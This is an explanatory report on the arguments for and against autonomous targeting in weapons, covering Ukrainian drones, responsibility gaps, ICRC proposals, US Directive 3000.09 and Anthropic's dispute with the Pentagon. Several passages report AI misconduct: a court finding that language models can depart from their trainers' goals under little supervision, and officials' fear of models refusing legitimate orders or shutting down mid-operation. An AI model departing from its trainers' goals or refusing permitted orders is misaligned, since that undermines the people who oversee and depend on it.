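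An invented example suggests that flying the interceptors needs automating more than approving the targets does. Suppose 60 drones arrive evenly over 10 minutes, and a pilot needs 5 minutes to fly an interceptor to each one. The defence then needs 30 pilots to do 300 minutes of flying in 10 minutes. If software flies the interceptors and a person takes 20 seconds to check and approve each target, the checking takes 20 minutes in total, so two people can do it. Automating the approval as well would save little labour, and the case for it becomes strong only if most of the drones arrive within the same minute.

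### Lost communications

An enemy can defeat a remotely piloted weapon by cutting its link to the pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that pilots fly by video, often lose contact just before they arrive.

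Ukrainian manufacturers have responded with terminal autonomy, in which software steers the drone through its final approach. With one widely used system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video, confirms it and switches on a lock. The software then tracks the target and steers towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the link works.

The pilot is out of contact with the drone for only a small part of its flight. If the drone flies at an assumed 20 metres per second and locks on from 1 kilometre away, it arrives 50 seconds later. A jammer with a radius of 250 metres would block the link for only the last 12 or 13 seconds. Until then the pilot could still call off the attack, if the designers provided a way to do so.

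The reported gains in hit rates are large:

| Source of the figure | Without terminal autonomy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian military and company interviewees, in CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators on most missions, in CSIS | 10–15% | No figure |
| Front-line operators on highly skilled pilots, in CSIS | 30–50% | No figure |
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who sells guidance modules, on one brigade, in The Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% |

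All of these figures come from people who make, buy or use the drones, and none comes from a controlled trial. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones might be marketing. The figures are also not fully consistent. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 15% to 75% would be fivefold, and 75% is less than twice the 40% hit rate of a highly skilled pilot.

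An assessor would also need to know which flights the percentages include. If the count starts when the drone locks on, it leaves out every drone that crashed or lost contact on the way. Units may also have saved the better drones for easier or more visible targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year, so the early results may not be typical. A strike anywhere on the tank or trench counts as a "hit", even if it doesn't do enough damage.

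Even so, the benefit is probably real. The mechanism is simple, several organisations report gains, and terminal autonomy directly addresses jamming, which is a major cause of failure. The size of the gain is much less certain.

Communications are still important. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that problems with the Starlink satellite network were threatening Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. Autonomy is one remedy, and fibre-optic drones are another, because they trail a cable that jammers cannot block. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The cable limits the drone's range, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

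How much autonomy a lost link justifies depends on when the link fails. If it fails after lock-on, the software only has to finish an attack that a person has chosen. If it fails earlier, designers must decide whether the drone returns, destroys itself, continues to a fixed position or looks for its own target. Only the last option lets the machine choose whom to attack. Wood and colleagues describe such lost-link functions as a fail-safe that people set up in advance, with limits on when it takes over.

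Some companies are working towards autonomous targeting. CSIS describes software that the firm ZIR is developing to find and attack targets in a specified zone without communications. It recognizes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. However, in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described what existed as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities. Those drones have the greatest difficulty staying in contact, so the need for autonomy has not been decisive even where it is greatest.

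### Military competition

A state that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that does not. This is a practical problem for Ukraine because Russia has about three times its manpower, by typical estimates. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with uncrewed systems. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy could multiply the country's drone forces "by a factor of 100".

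The US government makes a similar argument from a position of strength. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027, and said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the stated goal of a related project is military dominance "for decades to come". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that US policy must account for what adversaries are doing, because US forces will have to respond to their new weapons.

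If Ukraine is right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, at least one major military is already letting machines choose targets, which supports the premise that rivals will use autonomous targeting. But much of the US reasoning is about buying drones quickly and learning from combat, and a force can do both while people still choose the targets. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that people controlled remotely.

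The Pentagon says it can compete without giving up human decisions. An official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This goes further than the department's directive, which does not require a person to approve every shot. If the statement accurately describes US practice, the world's most powerful military does not yet think competition requires removing people from those decisions.

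Competition can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose each of two rivals scores 4 if it alone has autonomous weapons, 3 if neither has them, 2 if both do and 1 if only the other does. Each state gains a point by building the weapons, whatever its rival does, so both build them and score 2 instead of 3. Each therefore has reason to build the weapons if there is no agreement, but also to seek one. An agreement would be difficult to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waits for a person to approve an attack.

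An unreliable weapon may bring no advantage. If a force's drones attack decoys or its own vehicles, the force acts faster but wastes weapons and lives.

### A better estimate for a decision that people will make anyway

The case for an engagement-zone aid does not depend on any of these arguments. A fighter pilot has to decide whether to fire even without a good estimate, and a better estimate should mean fewer wasted or reckless shots. The United States paper makes a similar case for software that predicts the effects of weapons. It reports that planners can now produce estimates in minutes instead of hours or days, so they can check more often and choose a weapon or angle of attack that endangers fewer civilians.

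In an invented example, pilots have 100 opportunities to fire, and the missile could reach the target in 60 of them. If the pilots follow an aid that is wrong 20% of the time, both when the target is within reach and when it is not, they fire 56 missiles, of which 48 reach their targets and 8 fall short. With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, they fire 59, of which 57 reach their targets and 2 fall short. Reaching more targets is an improvement only if the pilots have identified those targets correctly.

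The main objection is that an autonomous agent can use an aid built for a pilot as its trigger, with a rule such as "launch if the kill probability exceeds 75%". Dantas and colleagues intended their 2021 estimator for simulated autonomous pilots. A neural network's speed is also more useful to an agent, which may compare thousands of possible manoeuvres before choosing one, than to a pilot, who looks at one number at a time.

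A launch rule also makes the estimator's errors more harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 situations the true kill probability is 80% in 100 and 20% in the other 900. The estimator wrongly gives 80% in 45 of the poor situations and is correct in the other 955 situations, so it is right more than 95% of the time. An agent with the 75% rule fires in 145 situations and can expect about 89 kills, a success rate of 61% rather than the estimated 80%.

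A pilot might recognize some of those 45 bad shots, for example because the target is already turning away, but an agent will do so only if engineers have built a separate check. An agent that learns by trial and error could do even worse if its training rewards high estimates, because, like the route planner described earlier, it may favour the situations the estimator gets wrong.

This objection supports controls on how armed forces use the estimator, but it is a poor reason to deny pilots a better display. Radar and altimeters can also supply data to an autonomous weapon, and nobody proposes removing them from cockpits. An assessor can approve the estimator for pilots' displays and still require new evidence before any program uses the estimates to launch a missile. That evidence would have to cover the shots the program actually chooses, how it identifies targets and when it must hold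 fire.

### How much autonomy each argument supports

*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists uses of autonomous functions in weapons, including attacking specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. Automatic missile defence does this, and so would a drone that searches a town for soldiers to attack, but the arguments for autonomous targeting do not support both equally.

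| Argument | What the evidence supports now | What would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | More precise guidance, and functions that make a weapon hold fire | Fair tests in which machines harm fewer civilians than people do |
| Speed | Automatic defence against missiles and drones | Evidence that other attacks are equally urgent and their targets equally distinctive |
| Lost communications | Finishing an attack on a target that a person chose | Software that can recognize a lawful target without help |
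| Competition | Weapons that demonstrably work better | No further evidence, if winning is the only test |
| Engagement-zone aids | Displays for a pilot who decides | Separate assurance for the whole chain from identification to launch |

The argument from speed is the only one that already justifies letting a machine select targets that nobody has seen, and it does so mainly in defence. The argument from restraint could justify much more, including weapons that search among civilians, but only if its central prediction is correct. The argument from competition supports whatever wins, so any limit has to come from law, agreements with rivals or a military's own judgement about which weapons it can trust.

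## What is the case against autonomous targeting?

Some objections to autonomous targeting depend on how often machines make mistakes, so they would no longer apply to a machine that was accurate enough. Others would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes, because they concern who is accountable for a death or whether a machine should ever choose to kill a person.

### Who answers for the deaths?

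In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It knows the soldiers are surrendering and attacks them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when an AI does it.

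Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible for the attack. The designers built the machine to make its own decisions, so it would be unfair to blame them for one they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission but could not foresee this attack. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that it makes the weapon unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. In Sparrow's view, killing enemies without this accountability treats them "like vermin", and courts could not prosecute war crimes if they had nobody to charge. Sparrow accepts that ordinary weapons sometimes cause accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that would typically have this result.

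The argument does not apply to a missile that a pilot fires after reading a range estimate. Sparrow thinks that "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Sparrow's imagined AI also has beliefs and goals that it revises with experience, whereas an image classifier has fixed weights and no goals. If a classifier marks a school as a barracks, investigators can ask who labelled the training images, who maintained the target database and who approved the strike. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects the argument even for the imagined AI, on the grounds that any machine that makes genuine decisions bears responsibility for them.

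The best reply is that commanders and states remain liable for deploying the weapon. A commander can be responsible for a predictable rate of errors without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks a wrong target in one mission out of 200. A commander who orders 1,000 missions should expect about five such errors, without knowing which missions will go wrong. Accepting those errors is a human decision, and so is deploying an untested weapon. The state is also responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and owes reparation even if no individual is guilty.

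This reply leaves part of the responsibility gap open. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so a court would probably acquit a commander who used a well-tested weapon carefully and was unlucky. Sparrow also wants a person to answer for the death, and compensation from a state does not provide that. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Volunteering for punishment does not make a person guilty, but having to accept this responsibility would give a general a strong reason to read the assurance case first.

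Assigning responsibility also requires records, because without them investigators may be unable to tell a reckless order from a software fault. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft US defence bill that would require systems to keep the data and logic behind their target selection. The bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

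### When the operator takes the blame

Sparrow thinks that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for now, but expects military pressure to eventually remove that step. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) suggests that approval may not solve the problem even while it lasts. After an accident with an automated system, blame often falls on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

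One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The accident had begun with a clogged filter, and it later emerged that managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters.

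A missile crew could end up in the same position. If the display shows a false missile track, as happened with Patriot in 2003, and the crew has only eight seconds to decide, the log will still record that a crew member approved the shot. The contractor that built the tracker and the officers who chose its default settings can then say that a human made the decision.

But operators do make mistakes. Elish accepts that those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and excusing operators altogether would give the next crew less reason to be careful. Elish also chose a handful of civilian accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often military inquiries blame the wrong person. A fair inquiry would ask whether the operator had the information, time and freedom to refuse. Testers can check this before the weapon enters service, and if they find that operators cannot realistically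 refuse, the people who field it anyway should take the blame.

### Should a machine decide to kill a person?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Their objection applies even when a machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier whom the law allows it to attack, because the soldier dies without any person having considered whether to take that particular life.

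Sparrow made a related argument in *Robots and Respect*, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy or actively show disrespect. A published response calls the contrast with accepted weapons "illusory". A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it, and many states accept that as normal. A defender of Sparrow's argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench at that moment, whereas nobody has decided to attack the people a weapon finds when it searches a district for an hour.

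The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replied in 2023 that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Psychological research shows that people often do none of this, especially in combat. On the *Vincennes*, for example, an officer reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Heller's reply works well against the claim that human deliberation protects victims in practice, but less well against the claim that people are owed a human decision even if it doesn't protect them. Many people would want a human judge at their trial even if they knew how often judges err.

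The disagreement becomes sharper when respecting dignity would mean more wrongful deaths. Suppose soldiers clearing a district would wrongly kill ten civilians and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill two. Anyone who treats dignity as an absolute bar has to prefer the soldiers and justify the eight additional deaths. Those who weigh dignity against other considerations can accept the weapons, but they have to say how many lives the weapons must save, which no test of the weapons can determine.

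The objection hardly applies to weapons aimed at missiles or uncrewed aircraft, because nobody is on board and no one decides to kill. If such a weapon shoots down an airliner by mistake, the deaths are just as terrible, but the fault is a wrong identification. Crewed aircraft fit less clearly, because a program that fires at a fighter is attacking a machine but will also predictably kill its pilot. The duty Asaro describes appears to cover that case.

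### What the Red Cross would ban

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two bans on autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The law requires people to judge before an attack whether it will spare civilians, which they cannot do if they don't know what the weapon will hit. The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people. The ICRC bases it partly on the ethical concerns above and partly on the difficulty of recognizing civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers.

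All other autonomous weapons would be subject to the limits on targets, area and duration described earlier. They could operate only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

An engagement-zone estimate could appear in weapons on either side of these lines:

| Use of the estimate | Likely result under the ICRC proposal |
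|---|---|
| A pilot chooses an aircraft, reads the estimate and fires | Not covered, because a person selects the target |
| A program selects incoming missiles and fires when they are in range | Restricted |
| A program selects crewed fighters and fires when they are in range | Restricted, because the target is a military object, although the pilot may die |
| A program selects individual soldiers and fires when they are in range | Banned |
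| A program changes its own targeting rules in service, so nobody can predict what it will attack | Banned |

The accuracy of the estimate has little effect on these results, because the ICRC is most concerned with who or what the weapon might hit. A range network with large errors could use up an air force's missiles without making its choice of targets less predictable, and even a nearly perfect one would not make a weapon acceptable if nobody can predict how it selects targets. The estimate does matter if missiles that fall short could land on a town, and the safety margin described earlier would then help to satisfy the requirement.

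States that oppose new rules reply that existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. They are right about the extreme cases. The proposal would add most for weapons that usually behave as expected, but the ICRC's word "sufficiently" does not set a threshold for them. One assessor might accept one wrong target in every 1,000, and another might accept no more than one in 100,000.

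Soldiers are unpredictable too, which is the basis of a second reply. But they differ from one another, so when the enemy adopts an unfamiliar uniform, some will misread it and others will not. Every copy of a targeting program with the same weights will make the same mistake when it receives the same data. An army with 1,000 such weapons may therefore see no errors for months and then hundreds in a day, which a commander could not foresee from an average error rate.

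The ban on attacking people has a clearer boundary, but its drawback is also clearer, because it would prohibit Arkin's proposed robot guard in a demilitarized zone even if tests showed that the robot shot fewer innocent people than human guards do.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose software the Pentagon was already using, refused to allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed did not yet exist.

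This objection may be temporary. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical", and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The objection is also narrower than it sounds, because Amodei was referring to weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely", whereas the US definition also covers weapons that somebody can stop. It also concerns general-purpose models, so it gives no reason to distrust a small network that only estimates ranges.

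Anthropic knows better than most how Claude fails, but Amodei's statement included no error rates that outsiders could check. The general concern is less controversial. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists among the undisputed facts that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

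The Pentagon's answer was mainly about authority. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to the court's order, Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had three days to accept the new terms. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

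That argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a supplier could change its terms in the middle of a war. But it is about who decides, whereas Amodei asked whether the model is good enough, and a model can perform badly even when its use is lawful in principle.

The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, since a customer can reject a restriction without planning to do what it forbids. The concern is still reasonable while the department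 is rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons.

Officials had their own worry about reliability, that Claude might stop working when troops needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The district court found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system, cannot see directly how the department uses it, and cannot enforce the usage terms by technical means. The disputed limits were therefore promises in a contract, which could not have switched off a weapon or stopped anyone from building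 one.

Testers can check for both kinds of failure in an exercise. They could include targets that the model should refuse to attack and count how many it attacks, then give it legitimate orders and count how many it refuses. They would have to repeat the tests for every new version of the model.

The dispute is now in the courts. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Defense News reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models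 shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The second designation stands in the meantime. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could be trusted to choose a target.

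### Faster wars and cheaper weapons

Autonomous weapons could also start or escalate wars by accident, because they leave less time to correct a mistake. Suppose a patrol boat fires at a neighbour's boat by mistake, and headquarters needs five minutes to discover the error and call the other side. If crews on both sides take two minutes to approve each shot, the two sides fire two more shots before the call. If software on both sides answers every shot within ten seconds, they fire at least 30.

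No war is known to have started this way, so the evidence is indirect. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push US share prices down sharply within minutes, and a five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Armed forces that are shooting at each other have no equivalent of an exchange that can impose a pause. In a wargame that the US research organisation RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. However, this was a single exercise, and its players were not risking real lives.

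The best reply is that machines can also calm a crisis, because losing a machine matters less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. But people flew that drone remotely and people decided on the response, so the case supports uncrewed aircraft more than autonomous targeting. It also shows the value of having time to reconsider, which automatic missile defence can help provide.

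There is already some evidence on whether autonomous weapons will spread. Years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the roboticist Noel Sharkey forecast that falling prices and easier technology would lead to a robot arms race, and that the weapons would arrive piecemeal and with little warning. Events in Ukraine fit his forecast of piecemeal arrival, as software took over the last seconds of a drone's flight while pilots still chose the targets. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Russia has since given software a larger role.

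The spread of autonomous targeting to armed groups and criminals is still mostly a forecast. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made attack drone used in Libya could operate without a link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that the drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. The forecast is plausible because commercial drones and image-recognition software are cheap and widely available.

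Some supporters of autonomous weapons reply that restraint by careful states would not stop others from copying the software. That is probably true of simple drones, but less so of long-range missiles and combat aircraft, which few countries can build and whose makers governments can regulate.

Testing does not get cheaper as fast as drones do. A thorough test programme costing $5 million, also an invented figure, would add $100 to the price of each drone for a force that buys 50,000 and $100,000 for a group that buys 50. The smallest buyers therefore have the strongest financial reason to skip testing.

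### Would a perfect machine settle the argument?

Amodei's objection would disappear if tests showed that general-purpose models chose targets reliably enough, but the tests would first need a definition of a lawful target, which nobody has managed to write. Testing could also answer much of the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons, at least in conditions similar to the tests. It would narrow the responsibility gap, because a commander who has seen the error rate cannot call the errors unforeseeable. To solve Elish's problem, organisations would have to change how they assign blame, though test results would give operators evidence to defend themselves.

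Asaro and Heyns would object even to a machine that never made mistakes, because their objection applies to correct attacks. Part of Sparrow's objection would also remain, because although a flawless weapon would commit no war crimes, Sparrow thinks somebody should also answer for the deaths of enemies who were lawful targets. Escalation would remain a danger even if every weapon followed its orders exactly, because two governments can each give sensible orders to return fire and still end up in a war that neither wanted.

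Some objections to autonomous targeting would hold even if the machine worked perfectly. They apply in full to a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, so someone who accepts them can reject that weapon without waiting for its test results. Most of them have little force against a battery that fires only at incoming missiles, and the dispute there is largely about the evidence that the system works.

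## Which rules apply, and who checks that they are met?

International humanitarian law already covers every weapon that uses AI, and some armed forces add testing rules of their own. Governments check their own compliance with both, mostly in secret. This arrangement is unlikely to change soon, because a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty.

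### What the law requires of a missile shot

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

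A range estimate does not help establish that a target is lawful, but it can matter for the other two duties. Suppose a pilot fires at a bomber on the far side of a town because the display wrongly shows it in range, and the missile falls short and hits houses. If the air force knew that its display overstated the range at that angle, investigators could reasonably ask whether it had taken feasible precautions. They would probably not fault it if nobody could have known about the error, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

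None of these rules sets a numerical limit on error. A developer cannot learn from the law whether an estimator may be too optimistic in 5% of cases or only 1%, so someone in the armed force has to set the limit and justify it.

### When does an estimator need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies or develops a weapon and when it buys one from abroad. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

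The reviewers are usually military lawyers. To decide whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, they need engineers to tell them how often it fails to and in what conditions. Article 36 does not specify how much evidence is enough, who should conduct the review or whether anyone outside the government may read it.

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that returns a distance is not a weapon by itself, but it affects how pilots use one. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one. For software, a sensible test is whether the change affects what the weapon might hit, where it might land or who decides to fire. The answers below apply that test, but they are judgements because the article does not mention software.

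| Change | Is a new legal review needed? |
|---|---|
| A network replaces the table behind a pilot's display and gives almost the same ranges | Probably not, but the lawyers who approved the missile should see the test results |
| Engineers retrain the network to reduce small errors | No, if the errors stay within limits that the lawyers have already accepted |
| A new motor lengthens the missile's range, and engineers update the network to match | Yes, for the missile, including the network |
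| The display begins to mark which aircraft are probably hostile | Yes, because the aid now influences the choice of target |
| A program fires whenever the estimate passes a threshold | Yes, because no person decides on the individual shot |

Frequent updates make this hard to apply. If engineers retrain a network every month and a full review takes three months, pilots will be using a newer version by the time the lawyers finish. The lawyers could instead approve limits in advance, for example by accepting any retrained version that uses the same seven inputs and overstates the simulated range in no more than 5% of cases. An update within those limits would need only an engineering check, while one that added an eighth input, such as the target's probable nationality, would go back to the lawyers.

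The UN expert group's 2026 report may widen what needs an Article 36 review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari's analysis in EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording would probably have excluded the station. Under the new wording, the station might count as part of the weapon system and need a review.

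An engagement-zone estimator could be in the same position. A battery that can fire without the estimate does not strictly need it, but the two operate together. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the group intended this result. The report does not change Article 36, so a government could reject the wider reading. Reviewing the estimator and the battery together would still be good practice, because an error in one may have an effect only through the other.

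### Which systems does Directive 3000.09 cover?

US Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons in addition to the ordinary legal review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

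The directive exempts several kinds of system from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by equipment such as missiles
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

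The systems in this table show where the lines fall.

| System | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-zone display for a pilot | Decision aid, not an autonomous weapon | No |
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same missile with a mode in which it searches for its own target | Autonomous in that mode | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Supervised autonomous | No |
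| Agent that selects an aircraft, reads the estimate and fires | Autonomous | Yes |

An agent that proposes a complete attack for a pilot to approve is harder to classify. Just Security says it is unclear where the directive puts AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander. If the pilot really selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. The category is the same if the agent offers one target and the pilot accepts it in two seconds, because the directive has no separate category for selections that a person barely examines.

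The exemption for defensive weapons also depends on what they attack and where. A supervised gun on a crewed ship is exempt when it fires at missiles, but an armed force could not rely on the exemption if it gave the gun a mode for attacking people on shore.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Just Security reads it as implying that the US military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

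### What testing does the directive require?

Exempt systems must still be tested. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need verification, validation and realistic trials, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. If developers change the software after the first operational tests, they must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. If the change gives the weapon a new way of operating, including through machine learning, they must test that too.

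For a missile with a retrained range network, regression testing might mean running the old and new versions on the same 50,000 simulated launches. Suppose the average error falls from 0.6 to 0.5 miles, but the new version overstates the range by more than 3 miles in 400 cases where the old one did not. Testers who looked only at the average could miss this new fault, which they would find by comparing individual launches. The directive gives them a good reason to make that comparison, but it does not set how many such cases should lead them to reject the update.

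It also does not specify how many trials are enough. Like the assurance framework described earlier, it would let one programme stop after 20 realistic engagements and another after 300, although 20 without a failure are much weaker evidence than 300.

### Has the Pentagon replaced it?

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

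Annual reviews make sense, because a policy for software can go out of date quickly. The worry is about what the department might remove. Gallego (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time to analyse the risks. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, asked six sets of questions:

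- How would the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations made by decision aids?
- Had the department assessed whether adversaries might exploit accidents to make allies close their bases and airspace to US forces?
- How was it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate the systems?
- What would protect civilians in countries that host US forces?
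- Were allies told when autonomous weapons entered their territory, and how often?
- Which staff were responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm?

The first question is the most useful for assurance because it includes decision aids, which the directive's weapon categories largely leave out. The question about bases also gives commanders a reason to care about safety, since they could lose an airfield after one accident. But Gallego did not ask for an error rate, the number of trials or the results of any senior review. Hegseth could have answered all six questions in general terms without revealing whether a particular weapon worked.

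The senator requested a reply to the letter by 26 June, but a single senator cannot compel one. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its review.

### Would Congress make the rules harder to change?

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review process into law, Liang reports. The defence department could then no longer remove the process by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

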